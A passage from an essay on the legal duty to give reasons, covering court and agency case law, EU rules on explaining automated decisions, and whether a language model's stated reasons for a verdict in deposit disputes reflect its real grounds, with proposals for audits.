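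The Supreme Court overturned this conviction too, by seven votes to two. It first noted that, in the trials with records of potential jurors' race, the prosecution had struck 41 of the 42 Black people it could have struck. At the sixth trial, the prosecution asked the five Black people it struck 145 questions in total, and asked the 11 white people who served on the jury 12 questions in total. A prosecutor who questions Black potential jurors more closely will find more facts about them to offer as reasons for striking them.

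The Court then compared individual potential jurors. The prosecutor said he had struck Carolyn Wright partly because she knew several defence witnesses and had worked at the same Walmart as Flowers's father. Wright knew 34 people involved in the case, but three white potential jurors each knew between 18 and 31. The prosecutor had not asked those three individual questions about their connections, as he presumably would have if the connections had worried him.

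This is a rough counterfactual test, because a court has to compare actual prospective jurors, who differ in many ways, whereas a researcher can change a single fact in a file. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, thought the comparison failed, partly because the furniture shop had once sued Wright over a debt. The majority concluded from the evidence as a whole that race had substantially motivated the strike. Very few defendants have evidence from six trials, and in a single trial the prosecutor's reason for striking Wright might have looked respectable. Mississippi dropped the charges in 2020.

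### Government agencies

Courts judge a government agency's decision by the reasons the agency gave at the time, but they seldom ask whether those were its real reasons.

In *SEC v. Chenery Corp.* (1943), the Supreme Court reviewed a decision by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets. The commission had refused to let a company's managers convert shares they had bought while the company was reorganising. It had relied on earlier court decisions, which the Court thought did not support the refusal. In court, the commission's lawyers argued that its experience with such reorganisations justified the refusal. The Court would not consider this argument because the commission had not based its decision on that experience.

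The commission reconsidered the case, reached the same result and this time relied on its experience. The Court upheld the new order in 1947. The rule therefore makes an agency put its own reasons on record before a court reviews them, but it does not prevent rationalisation, because an agency that loses can return with better reasons for a result it has already chosen.

In *United States v. Morgan* (1941), market agents at the Kansas City stockyards challenged the maximum fees that the Secretary of Agriculture had set for them. A trial court let them question him at length about how he had studied the evidence and whom he had consulted. The Supreme Court said that he should never have been questioned in this way, just as a judge may not be. The Court later allowed an exception where there is strong evidence of bad faith.

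*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) tested that exception. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens, saying that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Internal documents cast doubt on this explanation. About a week after taking office, Ross had begun working to add the question. His staff looked for another agency to request it, and after two refusals they considered adding it without a request. The Justice Department asked for the data only after Commerce had approached it.

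Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for the Court, found that the evidence before Ross could justify asking the question, which on the justification view should have been enough to uphold the decision. But a different majority of five, again including Roberts, found that the voting-rights reason "seems to have been contrived". In his view, agencies must give reasons so that courts and the public can examine "genuine justifications for important decisions", and an invented reason defeats that purpose. The department ran short of time and dropped the question.

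Roberts did not require Ross to disclose every motive. He accepted that an agency head may arrive with a policy in mind and ask lawyers to find legal support for it, and that an unstated reason does not invalidate a stated one. The problem was that Ross's stated reason did not appear to have motivated his decision. The order of events alone could not prove this, but Ross's staff had been exploring how to go ahead without a request, which suggests that the Justice Department's needs did not decide the matter.

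Thomas, joined by two other justices, objected that the Court had never before struck down an agency's decision "solely because it questions the sincerity of the agency's otherwise adequate rationale". He thought a judge who already distrusted an administration could make ordinary emails look like a conspiracy, and he expected opponents of every major policy to try to make such a case. The objection is serious because officials usually have several motives and a large department produces many emails. However, if courts could never look behind stated reasons, an official could invent a respectable one with little risk. The majority chose to look only when the evidence of a mismatch is unusually strong, so most stated reasons that weren't the real ones will go undiscovered.

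The English case of *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995) raised the opposite problem. The council had refused to house a family, saying they had made themselves homeless intentionally. When the family challenged this reason, a council officer swore that his real reason had been different. The Court of Appeal held the council to the reason in its decision letter. Officials may use later evidence to clarify their reasons and occasionally to correct them, for instance if a typist left out some words, but not to substitute fundamentally different ones.

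If the officer was telling the truth, the court ignored the real reason for the decision and reviewed one that had played no part in it. But the court could not reliably tell whether the officer was admitting the real reason late or inventing one after the fact, and the family had prepared their case against the reasons in the letter. The rule also encourages officials to record their real reasons the first time.

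### Why judges are different

The tenant in Leeds can't make the judge testify about whether she decided against him out of dislike, because English courts do not compel judges to give evidence about how they decided their cases. In *Fayerweather v. Ritch* (1904), the US Supreme Court likewise refused to let litigants use a trial judge's later testimony about his reasoning to undermine his judgment.

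The tenant can demand adequate reasons. The right to a fair trial in the European Convention on Human Rights includes a duty on judges to state them. *The Judicial Duty to State Reasons in the Age of Automation?* (Hendrickx, 2024) connects this duty with the transparency, accountability and legitimacy of judges' decisions. A judge can normally meet it by addressing the main arguments, even if the reasons she gives are not the ones that led to her decision.

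Appeal courts hold judges to their stated reasons less strictly than they hold agencies. In the 1943 *Chenery* decision, the US Supreme Court repeated that an appeal court should uphold a correct judgment even if the lower court gave a wrong reason for it. Agencies are treated differently because an appeal court can apply the law itself but cannot exercise discretion that Congress gave to an agency. In England, since *English v Emery Reimbold & Strick* (2002), an appeal court that finds a judgment poorly explained may invite the trial judge to supply further reasons. The judge writes these knowing that an appeal depends on them, so they are doubtful evidence of the original grounds for the decision.

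The usual reasons for not examining judges' motives are independence, finality and secrecy. A judge who expected the loser to cross-examine her might favour whichever party seemed less likely to cause trouble. Many losing parties would try to reopen their cases by accusing the judge of a hidden motive. Judges who sit together need to argue frankly and change their minds in private. The need for secrecy is weak when one judge decides a small claim alone, but the other two reasons apply just as strongly. And if people are often mistaken about what influenced them, as Nisbett and Wilson argued, questioning the judge might produce only another sincere but inaccurate explanation.

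Courts try to keep judges away from cases in which they are likely to be biased, rather than investigate their motives afterwards. An English judge must step aside, or recuse herself, if a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility of bias. The objecting party does not have to prove that she is biased.

*Caperton v. A.T. Massey Coal Co.* (2009) took a similar approach in the United States. The head of a coal company had spent about $3 million to help elect a judge to West Virginia's highest court. The judge then joined a three-to-two majority that overturned a $50 million award against the company. He had examined his own motives and concluded that he was impartial. The Supreme Court did not decide whether he was right, but held, by five votes to four, that the risk of bias was too great for him to take part.

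Recusal rules handle money and family ties better than feelings that arise during a hearing. In *Liteky v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court said that "impatience, dissatisfaction, annoyance, and even anger" do not establish bias. In an American court, the judge's irritation with a tenant who arrived late would almost certainly not have disqualified her.

Courts occasionally make an exception. Thomas Maloney, a Chicago judge, took bribes to fix murder trials. William Bracy, whom Maloney had sentenced to death, suspected that Maloney was especially harsh on defendants who had not paid, to avoid looking lenient. In *Bracy v. Gramley* (1997), the Supreme Court let Bracy search for evidence of this. But Maloney was already a convicted criminal by then, and few litigants could begin with evidence that strong.

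### Explanations of automated decisions

The European Union requires more when a computer makes the decision. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile operator had refused a €10-a-month phone contract to a woman known as CK because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had automatically assessed her as a poor risk. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitled her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Dun & Bradstreet said that it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. It also gave her a score that suggested very good credit, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

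The Court held that CK could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. If the real assessment differed from the one the company had described to her, it had to explain how it had reached the real result. The explanation therefore had to be faithful, and a plausible account of how credit scoring usually works would not be enough. The Court reasoned that people cannot effectively contest an automated decision unless they understand the reasons that led to it.

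The explanation also has to be intelligible, so a complicated formula or a description of every step is not enough. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. Like other counterfactual tests, this one can miss the real grounds. If her age and her address were each sufficient for a refusal, the company could truthfully tell her that changing either one alone would not have changed the result.

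CK may still be unable to check what the company tells her. An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the company to disclose its formula, the values it had assigned to her and a list of other scores from the six months before and after hers. The Court of Justice of the European Union did not require companies in general to disclose such a list. If a company says that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must show the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person may see. An independent body can then compare the explanation with the real procedure, even if CK cannot.

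A firm that let a language model decide deposit disputes in Vienna would struggle to meet this standard. It could not safely pass on the model's own explanation, so it would need to test what affected the verdict or have a separate program apply the rules. But the judgment covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, and it does not bind English courts.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also covers decisions people make with AI's help. Anyone seriously affected by such a decision can ask the organisation using the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 86*). The right applies to most uses the Act lists as high-risk. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) includes the administration of justice among them.

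Article 86 does not expressly require the explanation to be faithful. BEUC, a federation of consumer groups that campaigned for the right, argues in *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the reasoning in CK's case also applies to Article 86. This is reasonable, because the GDPR does not contain the words "actually applied" either; the judges inferred them from its purpose. But a deployer, the organisation using the system, could read Article 86 more narrowly. It might tell a tenant that an official had considered a model's recommendation and relied mainly on the inventory. That could be a true account of the official's decision, but the tenant would not learn that the model had recommended finding for the landlord because his statement came first.

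It is also unclear when people can start using this right. Article 86 falls under the Act's general start date, 2 August 2026. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex did not change that date or the article, but it postponed the rules for classifying systems as high-risk until 2 December 2027 for the uses that Article 86 covers. A deployer could argue that no system is legally high-risk until then, so the right has nothing to apply to. A claimant could answer that the article refers directly to the Act's list of uses, and that the legislators would have postponed it too if they had wanted to. Even after December 2027, the Act will generally not apply to older systems unless their design changes significantly, though systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030.

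### AI in courts and arbitration

The rules that courts and arbitration bodies have adopted for their own use of AI mostly concern accuracy and responsibility. In California, a court rule in force since September 2025 requires courts that permit generative AI to have a policy on its use, including steps to check the output for errors and bias. The rule doesn't apply to judges when they are deciding cases, which a separate, nonbinding standard covers. Checking a draft for errors can expose an invented precedent, but it can't show whether a sound argument affected the verdict.

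In arbitration, the parties pay a private decider instead of going to court. Under the Chartered Institute of Arbitrators' 2025 guideline, arbitrators should not hand their decisions over to AI, and they are responsible for everything in the award. They must therefore answer for the stated reasons, as a judge must under the duty of sincerity, but the guideline does not require anyone to test whether those reasons produced the result. England's Arbitration Act 1996 also allows the parties to agree to an award without reasons.

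## What a duty to give reasons is worth

Suppose the tenant in Leeds could prove that the inventory made no difference, and that the judge would have found for the landlord without it. He would probably feel cheated. But the duty to give reasons might still have been useful, because some of its purposes don't require the stated reason to be operative. Kochan (2026), in *The Declaration of Independence as Kindling the American Culture of Reason-Giving*, surveys the purposes that scholars have proposed. The table covers those that matter most for verdicts, along with advice to the loser:

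| Purpose | Must a judge's stated reason be operative? | Must a model's? |
|---|---|---|
| Letting others check for errors | On disputed facts, but not on points of law | No, if a reviewer decides afresh from the same file |
| Committing the decider to a rule | No | No, but somebody else has to enforce the rule |
| Disciplining the decision | The search for reasons must be able to change the verdict | The same, so the reasons must come first |
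| Telling the loser what to change | Yes, and other grounds may matter too | The same |
| Showing respect | It must at least be sincere | The operator must be honest about it |
| Exposing bias | No, because a false reason can help | No, and rerunning the case works better |
| Earning acceptance | No, which is a danger | The same |

### Checking for errors

Courts that allow appeals have to give reasons, as the Jewish law website Din Online (2016) points out in an article about rabbinical courts.

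An appeal court can check a stated reason on a point of law without knowing whether it influenced the judge. If she wrote that a signed inventory always settles the matter, and that is legally wrong, a higher court can correct her even if she really decided out of irritation. For disputed facts, it matters whether the stated reason influenced her. When a trial judge finds that a witness was evasive, appeal courts usually accept the finding because she watched him give evidence. Having watched him is a good reason to trust her only if his evidence led her to the finding. If a model is given only written documents, a reviewer can read everything it was given, so the reviewer has no similar reason to defer to it.

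### Reasons as commitments

Frederick Schauer's *Giving Reasons* (1995) gives the best-known account of how reasons affect later cases, which he restated in *Thinking Like a Lawyer* (2009). He begins by observing that a reason is nearly always more general than the decision it supports. Someone who says he is carrying an umbrella because rain is forecast implies that he would carry one whenever rain is forecast. When a California court held that a sand pile on which a child had died was not an "attractive nuisance" (a hazard that tempts children), its reasons applied to sand piles in general.

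The rest of the argument follows from this:

1. A court that gives a reason in one case in effect announces a rule for other cases.
2. People reasonably rely on that rule, much as they rely on a promise.
3. It is wrong to invite people to rely on something and then undercut it.
4. So the court has a commitment to follow its reason in later cases, unless it can justify an exception.

Schauer thinks this commitment matters in practice even when lawyers can dispute whether an earlier statement was binding. A lawyer who can point to the court's own words has an easier job than one who has to explain them away.

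Courts sometimes break the commitment. In *Shelley v. Kraemer* (1948), white homeowners had agreed not to let Black people own or occupy their properties. The US Constitution's guarantee of equal protection binds only the state, but the Supreme Court reasoned that private discrimination becomes state action when courts enforce it. On that reasoning, a court that helped a shopkeeper remove Black customers for trespassing would also be discriminating, but the Supreme Court did not apply its reasoning that far. Schauer observes that lawyers call a decision unprincipled when the court will not stand by its reason later, because this suggests that the court never took the reason very seriously.

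A commitment does not depend on what produced the original decision. A man who promises to help a friend move house is bound by his promise even if he made it only to impress someone else. Schauer thinks many judicial opinions, perhaps most, are not fully candid about how the judge decided. But a judge who never cared about inventories may be quicker to look for an exception when a tenant she likes has signed one. The commitment is therefore worth more if someone can hold her to it. In the deposit case it is not worth much, because a county court judgment does not bind other courts.

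A court that commits itself to a broad reason also restricts its decisions in cases it cannot yet foresee, so Schauer thinks it may sensibly give a narrow reason or none. He later worried that judges make rules while looking at a single case, which may be unlike the others the rule will govern. In response, Sherwin notes that modern judges openly create law for future cases when they explain their decisions. The operator of a model can reduce the danger of basing a rule on an unusual case by testing the proposed rule on a thousand old deposit files before adopting it.

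### Telling the loser what to change

People whose applications are rejected often want to know what to do differently next time. Computer scientists call this "recourse". In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, Arunkumar (2026) tested whether language models' explanations provide it.

In one of his cases, a family applied for American public housing. The family had more than $100,000 in net assets and owned a suitable home, and either fact was enough to disqualify them. Gemma-4-12B, a small Google model, gave only one reason, that their assets were too high. This reason was true, and the model cited the right regulation. But if the family reduced their assets and applied again, they would be refused again because of the home.

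A barrier is a set of facts that is sufficient for a refusal, but would not be if any fact were removed from the set. Changing the facts that an explanation cites, other than what the person is applying for, can reverse the refusal if and only if those facts include at least one from every barrier. If they miss a barrier, changing them all leaves that barrier in place. The family faced two barriers with no fact in common, so no explanation that cited a single fact could have been enough.

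Arunkumar wrote seven sets of rules as computer programs, so he could calculate exactly which changes would reverse a refusal. Four sets controlled access to computer systems, and three decided eligibility for food assistance, public housing and student aid. In six of the seven, when a request faced several barriers, one correct reason was almost never enough. He collected 141,750 explanations from 20 models. Under the standard instructions, each model received the rules, the request and the refusal, and had to explain the refusal in two to four sentences.

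When a refusal had several grounds, the leading commercial models cited enough facts to make a reversal possible 92–99% of the time. The rate was 44–97% for open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 23–70% for those with 8 to 21 billion. Longer reasoning raised the rates of four open models from 40–77% to 89–99%. Every group did worse as the number of grounds increased, and with four or more, even the commercial models averaged only 84%.

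Other models, acting as evaluators, rated 84% to 89% of the explanations 4 or 5 out of 5 for correctness, but these scores did little to separate explanations that offered a way out from those that did not. The evaluators did better when Arunkumar asked them whether acting on the explanation would work. GPT-6 Luna then scored a randomly chosen useful explanation above a randomly chosen useless one about 97% of the time.

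The easiest remedy was to ask for every rule that caused the refusal. This raised the rate by 14 to 61 percentage points in the 14 open models that had started below 90%, but also made their explanations longer. Asking for advice about what to change did not help the three smaller models Arunkumar tested. They usually proposed a specific change, but making it reversed only 17% to 21% of the refusals.

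These figures do not show how often real applicants get bad advice, because Arunkumar invented the cases and sampled combinations of facts that may be rare in practice. He also counted an explanation as successful if any change to the cited facts would work, even if the model had not suggested that change. Under the public housing rules, facts that an applicant could not reasonably change were enough for a refusal in 86% of the possible cases with several barriers. The most useful explanation in those cases would be that no change will help, but the study did not measure whether models gave it.

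Recourse can require more than a faithful explanation. Suppose a housing officer rejects the family's application because of their assets and never reads the page about their home. The home played no part in her decision, so a faithful explanation would leave it out. But the family needs to know that the home will block their next application.

This kind of advice is less useful to the tenant in Leeds, since he has already signed the inventory. He could photograph the carpet when he moves into his next flat, but that might not help him much if the judge really decided against him because he was curt.

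### Respect

The signers of the American Declaration of Independence wrote that "a decent respect to the opinions of mankind" required them to declare "the causes which impel them to the separation". Kochan treats this as an early example of a duty to give reasons. The signers were promising more than good arguments, because causes that impel people to act are the grounds they actually act on. Kochan also quotes Jerry Mashaw, a scholar of administrative law, who thought that exercising authority without giving reasons treats a person as "a mere object of the law or political power".

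A judge can show the tenant this respect by sincerely trying to explain her decision, even if she is mistaken about what influenced it. Hendrickx adds that giving reasons shows the parties that the judge has heard their arguments. For this, she must have considered those arguments, but they need not have decided the case.

It is unclear whether a model can respect anyone, but the company that uses it can respect tenants, for instance by telling them which parts of the model's explanation the company has tested.

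### Acceptance that the reasons have not earned

Henning and Langenbach (2024), in *Bridging the Human-Automation Fairness Gap*, measured how much reasons improve people's view of a decision. They recruited 4,250 people in Germany, matched to the population by age, gender and education. Each person read about an asylum seeker who wanted to move closer to his sister, a mother who wanted a place at a bilingual nursery, and a graduate applying for a master's course in psychology. Participants then read the authority's decision and rated its fairness on a seven-point scale.

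Half the participants saw letters signed by an official, and the others saw letters stating that the decision was fully automated. Some letters gave no reasons. Others mentioned only the "applicable regulations", or added the general criteria. The most detailed letters also explained the individual case. For example, the mother learned either that her chosen nurseries were full or that she might have got a place if she had considered nurseries further away. The table gives the increase in fairness ratings over letters without reasons:

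| Reasons in the letter | Human decision | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| "Applicable regulations" only | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| General criteria | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Criteria and what would have changed the result | 0.74 | 1.10 |
| Criteria and why this applicant got this result | 0.82 | 1.22 |

Participants rated automated decisions about 0.6 points lower than human ones when no reasons were given, and about 0.2 points lower when the reasons addressed the individual case. So reasons may help people accept automated decisions, at least when they are reading about somebody else's case.

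But Henning and Langenbach wrote the reasons themselves, and the participants could not check them, so an invented reason with the same wording would have received the same rating. Even the reference to "applicable regulations", which gave the reader almost no information, made decisions seem fairer. For the human decisions on the master's course, it did so about as much as an explanation of the applicant's own case.

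This is a serious problem for a duty meant to help people accept decisions. A company could make a biased system seem fairer by adding two sentences to each letter, and it could have a language model write them with almost no effort. If people then appeal less often, the company may take the drop in appeals as evidence that its decisions are good.

Staszewski (2009) argues in *Reason-Giving and Accountability* that a policy choice is democratically legitimate to the extent that officials support it with explanations that free and equal citizens with different interests could reasonably accept. An explanation can meet this standard even if it was not the official's actual reason for the choice. Mathilde Cohen did empirical research in a French administrative court that heard immigration cases, and argued in *Reason-Giving in Court Practice* that reason-giving often falls short of the democratic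 goals theorists set for it.

### Discipline and bias

The search for reasons can constrain a decision only if it can change the verdict. Evidence that it changes judges' verdicts is limited, and a model's answer is often fixed before the model has written much.

A decision-maker who is unaware of her bias cannot report it, and one who is aware of it has a motive to hide it. Spamann and Klöhn had to compare the judges' verdicts on the two generals to find the apparent effect of the defendant's character. But a false reason can help expose bias if someone checks it against other cases, as the Supreme Court did with the prosecutor's reasons in *Flowers*. Without them, the Court would have had less to compare.

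### The case for silence

If reasons do less than people hope, the parties may prefer to do without them. In *With no reason*, Zamir (2024) proposes that the parties to a civil dispute should be able to agree to a ruling without reasons, as long as the court approves. He argues that this would reduce the burden on judges and discusses ways to limit the disadvantages.

The proposal works best where reasons serve only the parties. A landlord and a tenant who want a quick answer can give up their own explanation. They cannot so easily give up the public's interest in knowing how courts apply the law, which is one reason to require the court's approval. Unequal bargaining is also a risk. A company that lets a thousand flats may want to keep unfavourable reasons out of the public record, and a tenant may agree without realising that this makes an appeal harder.

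Silence may sometimes be better even when giving reasons would take no extra time or effort. Putting an impression of a witness into words may distort a judge's memory of it, an effect called verbal overshadowing. In a hard case, a reason that produces a fair result may become a bad precedent. The US Supreme Court tried to avoid this in *Bush v. Gore* by writing that its consideration was "limited to the present circumstances". On Schauer's account, a reason limited to one case is odd, because reasons normally cover more than one. The Court might have been more straightforward if it had settled the election without claiming to explain the law.

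A court may also stay silent to leave room for public debate. In October 2014, the Supreme Court declined, without explanation, to review rulings that had struck down bans on same-sex marriage in five states. Marriages went ahead there, and debate continued elsewhere until the Court ruled for the whole country in 2015. It is hard to know whether the silence helped, because public opinion was already changing.

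These arguments support exceptions to the duty more than they support abolishing it. They also apply less well to models, because a model's reasons take seconds to produce and its operator can test whether asking for them changes the result.

### Three answers for AI verdicts

A company that uses a model to decide 10,000 deposit disputes a year could promise that the stated reasons reflect the real grounds of each decision, treat the stated reasons as public commitments, or rely on audits of the outcomes and offer the reasons only as arguments.

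Faithful reasons would be the most useful to the tenant because he would know which considerations had decided his case, though they would not make the verdict fair. They are also expensive to verify. Testing every combination of ten factors 100 times, at an assumed penny a run, would cost the company £1,024 to explain a verdict in a £400 dispute. Having a separate program apply the law would be cheaper, but it would leave the model's findings of fact untested.

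The company could instead publish a reason as a rule and check whether later verdicts follow it. Suppose the model finds for the landlord because a signed inventory outweighs an unsupported claim that the stain was already there. Over the next year, 400 disputes fit this description. The landlord wins 380 of them, but the tenant wins the other 20, and the model doesn't explain how those cases differ. An investigator finds that 18 of those 20 tenants had written polite letters, compared with half of all 400. If tone were unrelated to the exceptions, the chance of finding at least 18 polite letters among them would be about 1 in 5,000. The company has now found a ground that the model probably left out of its reasons, without working out what decided the original case. It should still check whether the polite tenants had better evidence.

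This approach uses Schauer's argument and gives the model a substitute for a judge's memory of her own rulings. The company must pay someone to decide which disputes each rule covers, decide whether a new version of the model inherits the old one's commitments, and accept some loss of flexibility. The main weakness is that a model can follow a rule perfectly while getting the facts wrong. If it tends to disbelieve tenants who say their signature was forged, its verdicts will all still be consistent with the published rule. A vague reason, such as "on balance, the landlord's evidence was stronger", also creates hardly any commitment to check.

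Outcome audits do not depend on the explanations. The company can swap the order of the statements, change the tone of the letters and have people independently decide a random sample of disputes. It can also compare how often different groups of tenants win. If about half the tenants win, it needs roughly 1,600 disputes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of five percentage points. Even then, the groups may have brought different kinds of claims.

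An audit finds only the influences that somebody thinks to test, and a good average does little to help a tenant who may have lost unfairly. If the company offers its stated reason as an argument, he still benefits because he can reply that the inventory does not mention the bedroom carpet. But he cannot tell whether his reply addresses what decided the case, so a person should have the power to reconsider the verdict on its merits.

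For a company with limited money, audits seem the best place to start, because they can reveal problems that every explanation leaves out. The company could then publish rules for common disputes and promise faithful explanations only for the parts of the decision that a separate program controls. Audits of an AI can also help individual tenants in a way that audits of a judge cannot. The company can run each of its 10,000 files several times with the statements in both orders, and send a dispute to a person whenever the order affects the result.
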